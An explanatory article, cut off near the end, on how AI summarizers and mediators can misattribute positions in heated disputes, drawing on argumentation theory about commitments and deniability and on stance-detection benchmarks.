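# How AI summarizers and mediators can represent what each person in a heated dispute actually said

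## What a participant's stated position is, and how a summary can get it wrong

An AI summarizer is a program that condenses a long text, such as a meeting transcript or a comment thread, into a short one. An AI mediator restates the views of people in a dispute to help them understand each other or agree. Both use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and both describe what particular people think. Those descriptions can be wrong even when every fact about the subject of the dispute is right. For example, a summary of a local dispute might give the correct street, date and cost but attribute to a resident an opinion she never voiced or one she explicitly rejected.

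A person's stated position on a question is whatever they have said they hold, reject or leave open, including any later correction. A summarizer has only the transcript to go on, so a denial counts as part of that position even though people sometimes deny views they privately hold.

### A dispute about a street

Suppose residents are arguing online about whether to close a street to cars. Amara supports the closure. Ben writes, "I'm not against closing the street. I'm against doing it before the bus route is moved." Chloe replies that Ben only wants to keep driving, and Ben denies wanting this at all. Dev jokes, "Brilliant, the ambulances can fly," and later writes that he is undecided.

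Here is a bad summary of the thread:

> Ben and Dev oppose the closure; Ben wants to keep driving; everyone agrees the buses come first.

Almost all of the summary is wrong, but it is fluent and plausible enough that someone who had not read the thread would have no reason to doubt it.

A stance is whether a message is for, against or neutral towards a target, which can be a person, a proposal or a claim. Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, separate stance from sentiment, the general emotional tone of a text. One can be positive while the other is negative. Another survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), gives the example of someone who supports a policy but describes it in a negative tone, as "harsh but necessary".

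A stance without its target means very little. Ben's message contains two stances, on two targets that sound nearly alike:

| | Closing the street | Closing it before the bus route moves |
|---|---|---|
| Amara | for | not stated |
| Ben | not against | against |
| Chloe | not stated | not stated |
| Dev | undecided | not stated |

### The errors, phrase by phrase

An attributed claim is a statement that a particular person holds, said or wants something. "Ben and Dev oppose the closure" contains two attributed claims, one about Ben and one about Dev. An attributed claim is a misattribution if the named person's own words don't support it.

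The claim about Ben moves his "against" from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand one, where he had explicitly said he was "not against". This is a reversal, an error that turns support into opposition or opposition into support. It is a mild case, because "not against" is slightly weaker than "for"; listing Amara among the opponents would be a full reversal. Still, anyone tallying positions for the council would now count Ben as an opponent.

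Dev's case is different because he never took a side. His joke hints at a worry about ambulances, and a reader might reasonably guess from it that he leans against. But that is only a guess, and Dev then wrote that he was undecided. An imputed implication is a view that the summarizer infers from a person's words, or from the group they seem to belong to, and reports as that person's own.

The summary's claim that "Ben wants to keep driving" comes from Chloe. It presents her accusation as fact and leaves out Ben's denial. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, a catalogue of errors in summaries of two-party dialogues, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) use the broader term "viewpoint distortion" for presenting any speaker's claim as fact. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake. It does more damage in a quarrel, because people who are quarrelling often describe each other. "Chloe says Ben wants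 to keep driving" would be accurate, but leaving out "Chloe says" makes the summary take her side.

The claim that "everyone agrees the buses come first" is false agreement, in which a summary assigns to all participants a view that only some of them hold. Only Ben mentioned buses, so the summary of the street thread presents one person's condition as a consensus. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), a paper on memory for group conversations, lists this among the known faults of group summaries. A summary can also present the majority view as everyone's and leave out the dissenters. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in summaries of film reviews, where critics gave opposite verdicts on at least one aspect of roughly 40% of the films.

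The summary also leaves out Amara, the only person who supports the closure outright, so a reader would conclude that nobody does. Leaving out a participant, or the part of their position that sets them apart from others, is an omission. Unlike a misattribution, an omission makes no false claim about anybody, so it calls for a different check from comparing the summary's claims with the thread. For this reason, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measures the two separately, with one measure for speakers who are left out and another for speakers whose positions are distorted.

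A correct summary need not be much longer:

> Amara supports the closure; Ben objects only to closing before the bus route moves; Dev is undecided; Chloe doesn't say.

That is 20 words against 17. The summary leaves out the spat over Ben's motives, which seems fair at this length. A longer summary could faithfully add "Chloe accuses Ben of wanting to keep driving, which he denies."

Standard automatic scores may not reflect how much better the second version is. Many compare the words or overall meaning of a summary with those of the source, and "Ben is against closing the street" differs from "Ben is not against closing the street" by only one word. Cunningham and his co-authors point out that a summary that reverses a speaker's position can still score highly if it preserves the rest of the content.

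### When words support a claim

Each verdict above comes from comparing a claim with the person's own words. The strictest kind of support is entailment. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Ben's message entails "Ben objects to closing the street before the bus route moves" and contradicts "Ben is against closing the street". It is neutral on "Ben takes the bus to work", which might be true but isn't settled by anything he wrote. Researchers call the task of sorting pairs of texts into these three classes natural language inference, and programs that do it are a standard tool for checking summaries.

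People in conversation often imply things without stating them. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) give the example of Sophie, who answers a party invitation with "I am too tired." She explicitly claims to be tired, but the reader has to infer the implied meaning, that she would rather not go. The researchers count both as entailments but label them separately, and they suggest that this distinction would help in evaluating summaries.

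The implied kind doesn't qualify under the strict definition, because Sophie could add "but I'll come anyway" without contradicting herself. That possibility makes inference risky in a dispute. Still, a summarizer that made no inferences would be close to useless. It couldn't even report that Ben would accept the closure once the bus has moved, which he strongly suggests but never quite says. But presenting every inference as a statement will produce imputed implications. A sensible rule is to use the person's own words instead of an inference whenever they have addressed the point directly, as Dev had, and as Ben had about driving.

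Software checkers are better at recognizing explicit entailments than implied ones. When Havaldar and colleagues trained a language model, T5-XXL, on each of four standard collections of examples, it recognized 90% to 98% of explicit entailments but only 50% to 71% of implied ones. They attribute the gap to the collections containing few implied entailments. T5-XXL is an older model, so the size of the gap may differ in current systems.

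People also disagree about what follows from a text. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues asked five annotators to label each of 225 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. All five agreed on 105 pairs. Where they split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.67 on a six-point scale, so they weren't just guessing. The sentences were about photographs, and the pairs were picked from those that earlier annotators had labelled neutral, so the same rate of agreement can't be assumed for political arguments. The result does suggest that some attributed claims will have no agreed verdict, although "Ben is against closing the street" does have one.

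### How a language model writes a summary

The model receives the whole thread and an instruction such as "summarize this discussion" as one string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the string and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the summary.

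The probabilities come from training. Engineers adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. As Pangtey and colleagues explain, developers then train it further on written instructions with example answers, and often on people's rankings of competing answers. Because of this later training, the model answers a request for a summary by writing one instead of continuing the argument about buses.

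The basic procedure doesn't require the model to list who holds which view. The connection between Ben and his condition exists only as one pattern among many in the model's computations. Ben's message uses "against" twice, and in the text that models learn from, people who object to street closures are presumably often drivers. Both patterns would make "Ben opposes the closure" a likely string of words. It is very hard to show that they caused any particular error, but we should expect this sort of error from a procedure built on likelihood.

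Older summarizers mostly copied sentences from the source, whereas current ones rephrase them. Copying is safer, but it can still misrepresent someone. If a summary includes Ben's second sentence without his first, he looks like an opponent. Rephrasing also requires replacing every "I", "you" and "it" with the person or thing it refers to. Ramnath and colleagues trace several of their error types to this switch from first-person speakers to a third-person narrator.

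The best current models would probably get a thread of six short messages right. Real disputes run to hundreds of messages.

### Why heated threads are hard

Research on summarization developed largely around news articles and scientific papers, which usually have a single narrator and a planned order. *CADS*, a review of work on summarizing dialogue (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024), describes the important points in a conversation as scattered across speakers and turns, among repetition, unfinished sentences and off-topic remarks.

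When many people discuss one subject, the meaning of a sentence depends partly on who said it. "The buses should come first" is a condition if Ben writes it and might be a concession if Amara does. *SpeakerMem-R1* describes an error in which a system merges who said something with whom it concerns. Chloe's remark is a likely example, since it concerns Ben but the bad summary presents it as his own wish.

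In *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making*, Lim, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the chats of 47 Japanese groups choosing a restaurant and compared its interpretations with those of human annotators. The model scored 0.98 out of 1 on who first proposed each restaurant, but only about 0.4 on why people liked or disliked a place, which they often left unsaid. It also made people seem more positive than they were, labelling 9.7% of neutral attitudes as positive and only 3.5% of positive ones as neutral. That bias might look different in a dispute where people are openly rude to each other. The gap between stated facts and unstated motives seems likelier to carry over, and it matters there because people in heated threads accuse each other of bad motives.

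Sarcasm makes a participant's literal words unreliable evidence of their position. A model that takes Dev's "Brilliant" literally will list him as a supporter, and one that recognizes the sarcasm may list him as an opponent. The only safe evidence of his position is the later message in which he states it.

Quotation causes a related problem. Suppose Ben had pasted Chloe's sentence into his reply before denying it. The words "Ben only wants to keep driving" would then appear in a message under Ben's name. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) documents that moderation software which missed the difference penalized people for repeating harmful language in order to object to it. That finding is a couple of years old and concerns classifiers rather than summarizers, but people still quote their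 opponents in threads as much as ever.

When someone changes their mind, a summary should give their latest position, but a new message should replace only earlier messages from the same person. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) note in *GroupMemBench*, a test of AI memory in group conversations, that memory systems designed for a single user settle conflicts by overwriting the older entry with the newer one. That gives the right result for Dev. Applied to Ben and Chloe, it would let her accusation erase his position, or his denial erase the fact that she made an accusation. On questions about decisions that had changed, the memory systems tested reached only 27.1% accuracy. This understates how well they would do in daily use, because the conversations were synthetic and Yang's team kept only questions that a baseline search system had already failed. It is more telling that plain keyword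 search over the original messages matched or beat most of the systems that first condense conversations into notes, so the condensing apparently causes many of the errors.

Replies can also be hard to interpret, because the stance of a message like "Exactly!" depends on which message it answers. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev was fairly good at detecting whether a message took a side but worse at identifying which side, and this second kind of error is how a summary reverses someone's position. The paper links Jev's trouble with conversations to reply relationships and the direction of the stance more than to length alone.

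### Where these summaries are in use

Meeting software uses AI to write minutes, and news sites and discussion platforms put AI summaries above articles and threads. Researchers have also tried using AI to summarize European Parliament debates, in the hope that citizens who would never open a transcript might read a one-page summary.

The volume of text is hardest for people to handle in public consultations. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models could read and sort thousands of contributions, which now takes teams of trained facilitators. They want AI to support public deliberation but warn that minority views often get less than their share of a machine-written summary. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets conditions for governments that use such tools to listen to the public. Among other conditions, summaries should preserve disagreement,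 officials should be able to trace them back to the original comments, and the people they describe should be able to contest them.

Since April 2026, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has used a language model to summarize asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. An asylum interview isn't a dispute among several people, but a summary that misreports what was said could seriously harm the applicant. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the ministry checked 203 of these summaries and that 45 failed. The ministry has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 45 misreported what the applicant had said. Applicants may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, so they can't deny anything in it.

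## When a denial settles what someone thinks: the philosophical arguments

People in a dispute often deny holding a view that someone else has pinned on them, and a summarizer then has to decide how much the denial counts for. One answer is that it settles the matter. The argument runs like this:

1. People have special authority over their own commitments, meaning the positions they have taken on in a discussion.
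2. A summary of a dispute reports the participants' commitments.
3. So if a participant has denied holding a view, the summary must not attribute that view to them.

Both premises are roughly right but need qualifying. It helps to start with the second, because how much authority people have depends on what a commitment is.

### What goes into a commitment store

The idea comes from the Australian logician Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* appeared in 1970. He studied what he called dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his definition of such a system as "a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues", in which people take turns speaking under a set of rules. Each participant has a commitment store, a running record of what they have accepted and not withdrawn. Asserting something adds it to the store, and saying "no commitment"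 removes it. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, notes that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed" and that his theory of dialogue does not involve inner states.

A summarizer working from a transcript can report what people said without settling what they believe, which can be hard to determine. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Kaipeng, who has been won over by the Stoics and sincerely judges that death is not bad, yet trembles on the battlefield and tries to avoid dying. Philosophers can argue about what Kaipeng really believes, but "Kaipeng says that death is not bad" is accurate either way.

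Deciding what belongs in a speaker's commitment store still takes judgement. Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Establishing Commitments Between Ambiguity and Misquotation*, stress that one must work out what an utterance means before deciding what it commits the speaker to. A speaker can also accept a claim without having to defend it. In an example from Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999), Peter asks Olga whether she would agree that the almanac is right, and she says yes. Peter may now use this in his argument about the skating weather, but he may not demand that she defend it, because she only conceded it. Krabbe calls that demand a subtle kind of straw man. A summary that said "Olga argues that the almanac is reliable" would make the same mistake.

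Summarizers shouldn't copy every rule in these formal systems. According to *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998), Hamblin and Mackenzie's system requires a participant who disagrees with a statement to deny it explicitly. That rule is reasonable when two people take turns. But nobody answers everything in a thread of 300 messages, so a summarizer that treated silence as agreement would report many agreements that don't exist.

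### What kind of authority people have

If commitments are public, it seems odd to say that anyone has special authority over them. Anybody with the transcript can check what Olga said, and Olga herself may misremember it.

Olga does have the power to change her commitments. Only she can take on a position in her own name or withdraw it. This is more like the authority to resign from a job than the authority of an eyewitness. Her manager may know that she wants to leave, but he can't resign for her.

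When someone says "I don't think that," her denial is normally decisive about what she thinks now. But "I never said that" is a claim about the transcript and may be false. If it is, an accurate summary would report that she said it earlier and now rejects it.

Commitment theory also contains a rule that counts against the whole argument. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, divides a person's commitment store into a light side, which holds commitments the person has expressed, and a dark side, which holds commitments others can only surmise. In Walton's example, Smith has often told his wife that family comes before work, but when their daughter falls ill at day care, he wants to stay in his business meeting. His wife can reasonably suspect that he is more committed to his job than he admits. In some of Walton's formal games, if a player replies "no commitment"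 to a statement on his dark side, it moves at once to the light side, where his opponent can use it against him. If real commitments work this way, a denial can be wrong.

But the rule works only because the dark side in the game is a definite set of propositions that the rules can refer to. Nobody has such a list for Smith. His wife has a good guess, and Walton tests such a guess by asking, "Are you committed to this or not?" In Krabbe's dialogue, Peter does roughly this when he tells Olga that she has always trusted the almanac and can't deny it. She concedes that she adores it, which puts the commitment on the record. A mediator can ask people such questions, but a summarizer working from a finished transcript usually can't and has to rely on a guess.

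### Denying what follows from one's own words

Sometimes a person denies a view that their other statements entail. In *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies*, Krabbe (1990) discusses another of Walton's examples. George, a committed socialist fed up with postal strikes, argues that private enterprise should take over the Post Office. His friend Bob replies that socialists don't think private enterprise should run state functions.

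Suppose George's socialist principles entail that the Post Office should stay public, but George denies that it should. His statements can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine which one he should give up. He could drop his proposal or decide that his socialism allows exceptions. Anyone who writes "George thinks the Post Office should stay public" makes that choice for him and attributes to him a view he just denied. Krabbe's later paper states the general rule that someone who rejects an argument's conclusion must give up at least one of its premises. In the paper's example, that person chooses which premise to give up.

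The inconsistency doesn't show that George's denial is dishonest or careless either. Krabbe argues that one purpose of discussion is to expose hidden inconsistencies, which would be impossible if people weren't allowed to express them. Inconsistencies are also hard to spot, and in any reasonably rich language there is provably no general mechanical test for whether a set of statements is consistent.

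People can reasonably deny what their statements jointly entail. In what philosophers call the preface paradox, an author stands by every claim in her book but writes in the preface that some of them must be wrong, because people are fallible. Her claims together entail that the book contains no errors, but it would be absurd for a summary to present that as her opinion.

A denial looks weaker when the denied claim follows in one short step from what the person said. Say a club member writes that the whole committee should resign, and later denies wanting the treasurer, who sits on the committee, to go. She may have forgotten about the treasurer, or she may have been exaggerating. The summary "She called for the whole committee to resign but says she didn't mean the treasurer" is accurate in either case. A mediator could also ask her which she means. Hamblin's system has a move for this,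 "Resolve", which requires a participant who is committed to both a statement and its negation to withdraw one.

### Denials that look insincere

The philosopher Paul Grice coined the term "implicature" for what people convey without saying it. He observed that speakers can usually cancel an implicature, as Sophie could after saying she was too tired for the party. Doing so straight away clears up a misunderstanding, but denying the implicature later, after listeners have understood it, can be a way of dodging responsibility.

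Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* explains how speakers can hint at something and then deny it. A speaker says something innocuous to convey something risky, and the hearer works out the risky message from shared assumptions, tone or a pause. When challenged, the speaker pretends that different assumptions applied, under which the words meant something harmless. Everyone present may know this is a pretence, but it is hard to prove because nobody stated the assumptions.

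Camp's main example is a conversation between Donald Trump and James Comey, then director of the FBI, about Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. Comey later testified to a Senate committee that Trump had told him, "I hope you can let this go." Senator James Risch argued that these words were not an order. Comey agreed, but said he had taken them as a direction.

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker thinks a denial of this kind can never fail, because a hearer can establish what a speaker stated but not what the speaker insinuated, which depends on private intentions. Camp disagrees, holding that deniability lasts only as long as the words have some other reasonable interpretation that would have made them at least minimally cooperative in that conversation. If every reasonable interpretation carries the objectionable message, the speaker is responsible for it whatever they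 say afterwards. She cites bank robbers in the 1920s who asked a cashier about his children and said it would be a pity if anything broke up his nice little family, which nobody could reasonably take for small talk.

American courts apply a similar standard to speech outside the courtroom. One court held anti-abortion activists liable for posters that listed doctors' names and addresses but did not explicitly threaten them. The court considered the context, including several murders of abortion providers in the preceding three years.

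Camp's argument is stronger, so the first premise has an exception, but summarizers should use it rarely. Courts take evidence about the setting and hear the accused, whereas a written transcript lacks the intonation and gestures that a skilled insinuator relies on. Camp notes that these are hard to convey in a report. People also differ about what a text implies. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, annotators disagreed even over plain sentences about photographs.

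Some insincere denials include claims that anyone can check. In 2016 Trump publicly invited Russia to find Hillary Clinton's missing emails. He later said that he had been joking in front of 25,000 people and that the media had cut the laughter. As Camp points out, he had said it at a small press conference where nobody laughed. A summary can correct his claim about the audience, but no transcript can establish what he intended.

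Coded political speech is harder still. Saul's *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018) opens with a strategist's account of how politicians moved from open racial slurs in 1954 to phrases like "states' rights" and then to talk of tax cuts. Saul distinguishes intentional dogwhistles from unintentional ones, since people can pass on a coded phrase without knowing the code. These people are telling the truth when they deny the hidden meaning, but in writing they may look exactly like someone who knows it.

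### Changed minds

Krabbe points out that argument can resolve a dispute only if someone gives up a claim or a doubt. So a summary of a productive discussion should contain several changes of mind, and it must report accurately how far each one went.

In another of Krabbe's examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold because, according to John, the almanac predicts it. Olga asks what good the almanac is. Peter admits that it may not be much good and points to the weather reports instead. He has given up one argument, along with everything that supported only that argument, such as John's reliability, but he still stands by his forecast. If Olga now asks whether John can be trusted, Krabbe counts her challenge as a straw man. A summarizer that writes "Peter relies on the almanac" makes the same mistake, even though Peter did once rely on it. It would also be wrong to write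 that Peter has changed his mind about the weather.

Promises and offers are harder to take back. A man who promises to be home at six for dinner guests, and then rings to say ten, has withdrawn his commitment but still owes an explanation. Walton describes a commitment in a negotiation as a concession made to encourage a similar one from the other side. If a neighbour offers to pay half the cost of a fence and then denies being willing to pay anything, the other neighbour may already have given something up in return. A mediator who reported only the first neighbour's latest position would leave out the other's grievance.

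### Rejecting a label

A man who wants to halve the number of work visas might say, "I'm not anti-immigration." He probably is by his opponents' definition, which covers anyone who wants fewer immigrants. But he may use the term for people who dislike immigrants, and he may well not be one of them. His denial settles that he rejects the description. It doesn't change his position on visas or settle what "anti-immigration" means, since no speaker has special authority over the meaning of a public word.

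The best summary reports the policy: "He wants to halve work visas and rejects the label 'anti-immigration'." This doesn't weaken his opponents' case, which presumably rests on what he proposes. If the dispute is partly about the label, the summary can add that his opponents apply it to him.

Labels that people accept can mislead too. Walton describes critics of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had proposed a vastly expanded national health-care system. The critics said real conservatives should oppose the proposal, while defenders spoke of "capitalism with a big heart". Walton thinks the conservative label creates a strong enough presumption for the Foundation to owe its critics an explanation. It would still be wrong to report, based on the label, that the Foundation opposed its own proposal.

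### Crediting the inference, and the problem of evasive speakers

Comey's testimony suggests a method that works in most of these cases. He repeated Trump's words, agreed that they were not an order, and said separately how he had understood them. He also described the circumstances, including that the two men were alone and that an awkward silence followed. Camp observes that this gave Comey's audience the evidence to conclude that Trump had obstructed justice, without Comey having to assert it.

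A summarizer should report both the statement and the denial, and attribute any inference to whoever draws it. If none of the participants drew it, the summarizer should say that the inference is its own. When a man denies threatening a woman and his words can be read in other ways, it is more honest to write "This could be read as a threat" than "he threatened her."

The method has a drawback even when everyone is sincere. Camp notes that answering an insinuation, even to reject it, brings it further into the conversation. A summary that reports Chloe's accusation about Ben's driving along with his denial still leaves the reader thinking about his driving. Leaving such accusations out is often kinder and no less accurate, unless the dispute depends on them.

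A more serious complaint is that the method protects people who choose their words so they can deny them later. *Sounds of Silence, or Are We Responsible for What We Avoid Saying* (2017), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses Risch's questioning of Comey. It argues that if even the remotest reinterpretation counts, insinuation becomes a "get out of jail free" card. A politician who understood the method could hint at whatever he liked, deny it, and get a machine-written summary that records only the innocent meaning.

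Part of the reply is that the method omits only the flat statement that the speaker holds the view. It keeps his words and other people's interpretations of them. A reader who sees the robbers' remark to the cashier in quotation marks will understand it. If the remark has only one reasonable interpretation, Camp's exception also allows the summary to call it a threat.

Deniability also has decent uses. Camp mentions people who hint at romantic interest or float the idea of a raise. An April 2026 MIT News article on the philosopher Sam Berstler's work gives the example of Linda, who is angry that her colleague Brad has revealed company secrets. She stays courteous in official dealings and shows her resentment informally, because accusing him outright might start a bigger fight than she is willing to have. A mediator that announced "Linda resents Brad" would be accurate but might start that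 fight.

These replies don't help much when the summary is one line long. It can't fit the words, the context, the denial and somebody else's interpretation, and leaving any of them out will favour one side. Keeping only the literal words and the denial favours the evasive speaker. Saul warns that philosophers who attend only to what speakers openly express may miss what is most powerful in political speech, and summarizers may too. Still, developers who write rules for their models have to choose some default. An honest person who has said plainly "I don't think that" can do little else, and in ordinary disputes such people probably outnumber skilled insinuators by a wide margin. That is a guess, and it might well be wrong about presidential press conferences.

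### Distortions that a denial can't fix

A summary can respect every denial and still be unfair. A straw man is a distorted version of someone's view, attacked or reported in place of the real one. *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (Oswald and Lewiński, 2014) uses a stricter definition, which requires both a misrepresentation and the aim of refuting the person misrepresented. A summarizer normally has no such aim, so its errors are straw men in form only, but they can do similar damage. *Fooling the Victim* (2021) argues that a straw man typically fools onlookers, not the person whose view it distorts. It quotes the philosopher John Casey's remark that this works especially well when the victim isn't around to respond. People who read a summary instead of the thread are onlookers of this kind.

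Some forms of the straw man involve no misquotation. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) distinguishes misrepresenting an opponent from selecting a weak one. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) notes that the second form, the weak man, can be "scrupulously accurate". A summary commits this fault when it illustrates one side of a dispute with that side's silliest message, and a denial can't correct it because somebody did write the message. The hollow man is a view that nobody holds, usually introduced by "some people say". No one is in a position to deny it because it is attributed to no one by name. The remedy is to tie every view in a summary to at least one message.

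Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, also describe the iron man, an inappropriately strengthened version of someone's argument. Language models write fluently, so they would probably do this by accident, turning a rambling complaint into a clear case that the person never made. The person who complained might be delighted, but everyone else would think the argument was stronger than it was.

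### Accuracy and false balance

Polishing a weak case can contribute to false balance, the presentation of views as equally well supported when they aren't. A familiar example is a television debate between a climate scientist and someone who denies that the planet is warming. The programme may describe both guests' opinions accurately and still suggest that scientists are evenly split.

A summary represents a person accurately if the claims it attributes to them match their words. Respecting a denial is part of this accuracy, but it doesn't entitle the person's view to equal space. Balance is a separate matter of how much space and weight each view gets. If 40 residents favour a scheme and two oppose it, the summary should describe the two residents' objections correctly, but "residents are divided" would mislead. Giving the numbers mostly solves this, though the number of people on each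 side can't settle a factual question. If the argument is about whether the tap water contains lead, a summary can mention the test results without attributing them to any resident.

A summary can also create false balance when it reports a denial. Suppose a councillor says he never voted for the budget, but the minutes show that he did. Writing "He denies voting for it, but others say he did" makes a settled question look open. Whether he supports the budget today is for him to say, but how he voted is on record.

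## Tests of stance detection and argument mining

A summarizer can't apply a rule about respecting denials unless it can tell which side a message takes. Researchers test that skill on its own, usually one message at a time. Stance detection means labelling a message's stance towards a target. Argument mining means finding the claims and reasons in a text and working out which reasons support or attack which claims.

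### How a stance test works

Each test item consists of a message and a target, plus the earlier messages if it comes from a conversation. The model picks a label, and researchers compare it with the human annotators' label. The instructions in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* are typical. The model may use the earlier conversation only to interpret the message it is labeling. It should answer "neutral" if the message shows no stance, is unrelated to the target, only reports information or is too ambiguous to judge.

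Dev's "undecided" and a remark about the weather would both be labeled neutral towards closing the street, but a summary should report Dev's indecision and leave out the remark.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items with the right label. It can hide complete failure on a rare label. Suppose that of 100 messages about the street, 50 are for the closure, 44 are against and six are neutral. A program that labels the six neutral messages "against" and gets everything else right has an accuracy of 94%, although it never recognized a neutral message.

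For this reason researchers also compute an F1 score for each label:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

For the label "against", false alarms are messages that the program wrongly labeled "against", and misses are opposing messages that it labeled something else. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a label with six messages counts as much as one with 50.

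| True label | Messages | Correct | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Against | 44 | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Neutral | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.00 |

The macro-F1 here is about 0.65, or 65 on the 0-to-100 scale that most papers use.

Some researchers leave the neutral label out of the average. Niu, Dai and colleagues (2025) average only the F1 scores for "favor" and "against" in *MT2-CSD*, a collection of 24,457 labelled Reddit posts and comments, though 42% of the items carry the label "none". A program still loses points if it assigns a stance to a neutral message, because that counts as a false alarm. But the program in the table would score 97 on this average, so readers comparing published results need to know which average the researchers used.

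### The same message with different targets

Many tests fix the target in advance, for example "Donald Trump" or "Bitcoin". Others use the message that someone is replying to, and some researchers call this "dynamic stance". The two kinds of test can give different answers for the same words. Ben wrote, "I'm not against closing the street. I'm against doing it before the bus route is moved." The correct label depends on what we compare this with:

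| Target | Ben's stance |
|---|---|
| Closing the street | neutral |
| Closing it before the bus route moves | against |
| A post reading "Close it tomorrow, buses or no buses" | disagrees |
| A post reading "Nothing should happen until the buses are sorted out" | agrees |

An annotator could reasonably label the first row "for", since Ben seems willing to accept the closure eventually. The stances in the last two rows are clear and opposite.

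Readers of a summary mostly want to know who supports the closure, but people in a thread are replying to each other. A summarizer therefore has to work out each person's stance on the closure from their stance towards the message they answered. Ameen, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *TruthStance*, propose a way to do this for conversations on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. They use a language model to label each comment's stance towards the message it answers, then follow the chain of replies back to the original post. In their example, a comment looks like support for the original poster when read alone, but is opposition when read with the reply in between.

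A commenter's stance toward a neutral reply doesn't show their stance toward the original post, so the researchers exclude everything below such a reply. The method also assumes that stances combine along the chain of replies, which is risky in a quarrel. Suppose Amara proposes the closure, Ben objects to the timing and Chloe accuses Ben of only wanting to drive. If two disagreements count as an agreement, Chloe is recorded as supporting the closure, though she never said so and may simply dislike Ben.

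Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of three models on hand-labelled comments, with 84% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 78. OpenAI's o3 scored 67 when told to reason step by step, but only 32 when the prompt also included worked examples. A drop that large suggests a problem with the prompt more than with the model's grasp of arguments. Whatever the cause, a model's score from a single prompt can be misleading.

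### Replies that contain pictures

In *MMDS-Bench*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 3,482 pairs of messages from X. Each pair is a post and a direct reply, each with at least one image, such as a meme or a screenshot. The model must choose one of seven labels for the reply: agreement, disagreement, elaboration without taking a side, sincere question, neutral, unrelated or NA. Mockery counts as disagreement. NA is for replies that have several equally reasonable interpretations or that nobody can interpret clearly.

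Two annotators independently labelled 600 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.9% | 42.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 41.5 |

The macro-F1 scores are very low, but they depend heavily on rare labels. The data contain five questions, 14 neutral replies, 45 unrelated ones and 47 marked NA. These four labels make up 3% of the pairs but carry four-sevenths of the weight in the score. Gemini's F1 was 85 on agreement, 87 on disagreement and 35 on elaboration, an average of 69. It scored zero on neutral, but 14 examples are weak evidence.

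The results for the NA label are more worrying. Ten of the 12 models scored zero, and across all the models 59% of the answers for these replies were "disagree". A summarizer that made the same error would list people as opponents when human readers couldn't tell what they meant. The models also labelled 40% of agreeing replies as disagreement, though the weaker models made many of these errors. Ministral3-8B, a small model, had an F1 of only 9 on agreement.

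To find out where the errors came from, Ding and colleagues also had each model explain the post, the reply and the relation between them before choosing a label for 800 of the pairs. Three other AI models then scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Gemini averaged 4.92 for the post, 4.89 for the reply and 4.33 for the relation. When models chose the wrong label, the averages were 4.51, 4.24 and 2.20. The researchers conclude that the relation is the main difficulty.

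The scoring probably exaggerates this. An explanation could get full marks for the relation only if it supported the correct label, so a model that chose the wrong label would nearly always score badly. The high scores for the separate messages are better evidence, and they suggest that models often understand both messages but misjudge how one responds to the other. For example, a model could paraphrase Ben's message perfectly but misreport whether he supports Amara's proposal.

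Annotators had also marked each pair for five kinds of difficulty. Average accuracy across the models was 76% on pairs with none of them and 26% on pairs with all five. When the only difficulty was a non-literal reply, such as sarcasm or a meme, accuracy was still 72%. It was 32% when the only difficulty was that the original post's claim was unclear, though only 19 pairs fit that description.

Text-only disputes should be easier, since GPT-5.1 got 76% of pairs right when both messages included text alongside the images, and 46% when both were images alone.

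### Errors in longer conversations

Several of the same researchers had earlier built ZS-CSD, a test of longer conversations from Weibo, a Chinese social network. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025) describes its 17,063 samples and 280 targets. "Zero-shot" means that none of the test targets appear in the training data. The best model at the time, a small one the researchers had trained for the task, reached a macro-F1 of only 43.8. The researchers examined 300 of its errors and sorted them into four types, some under more than one.

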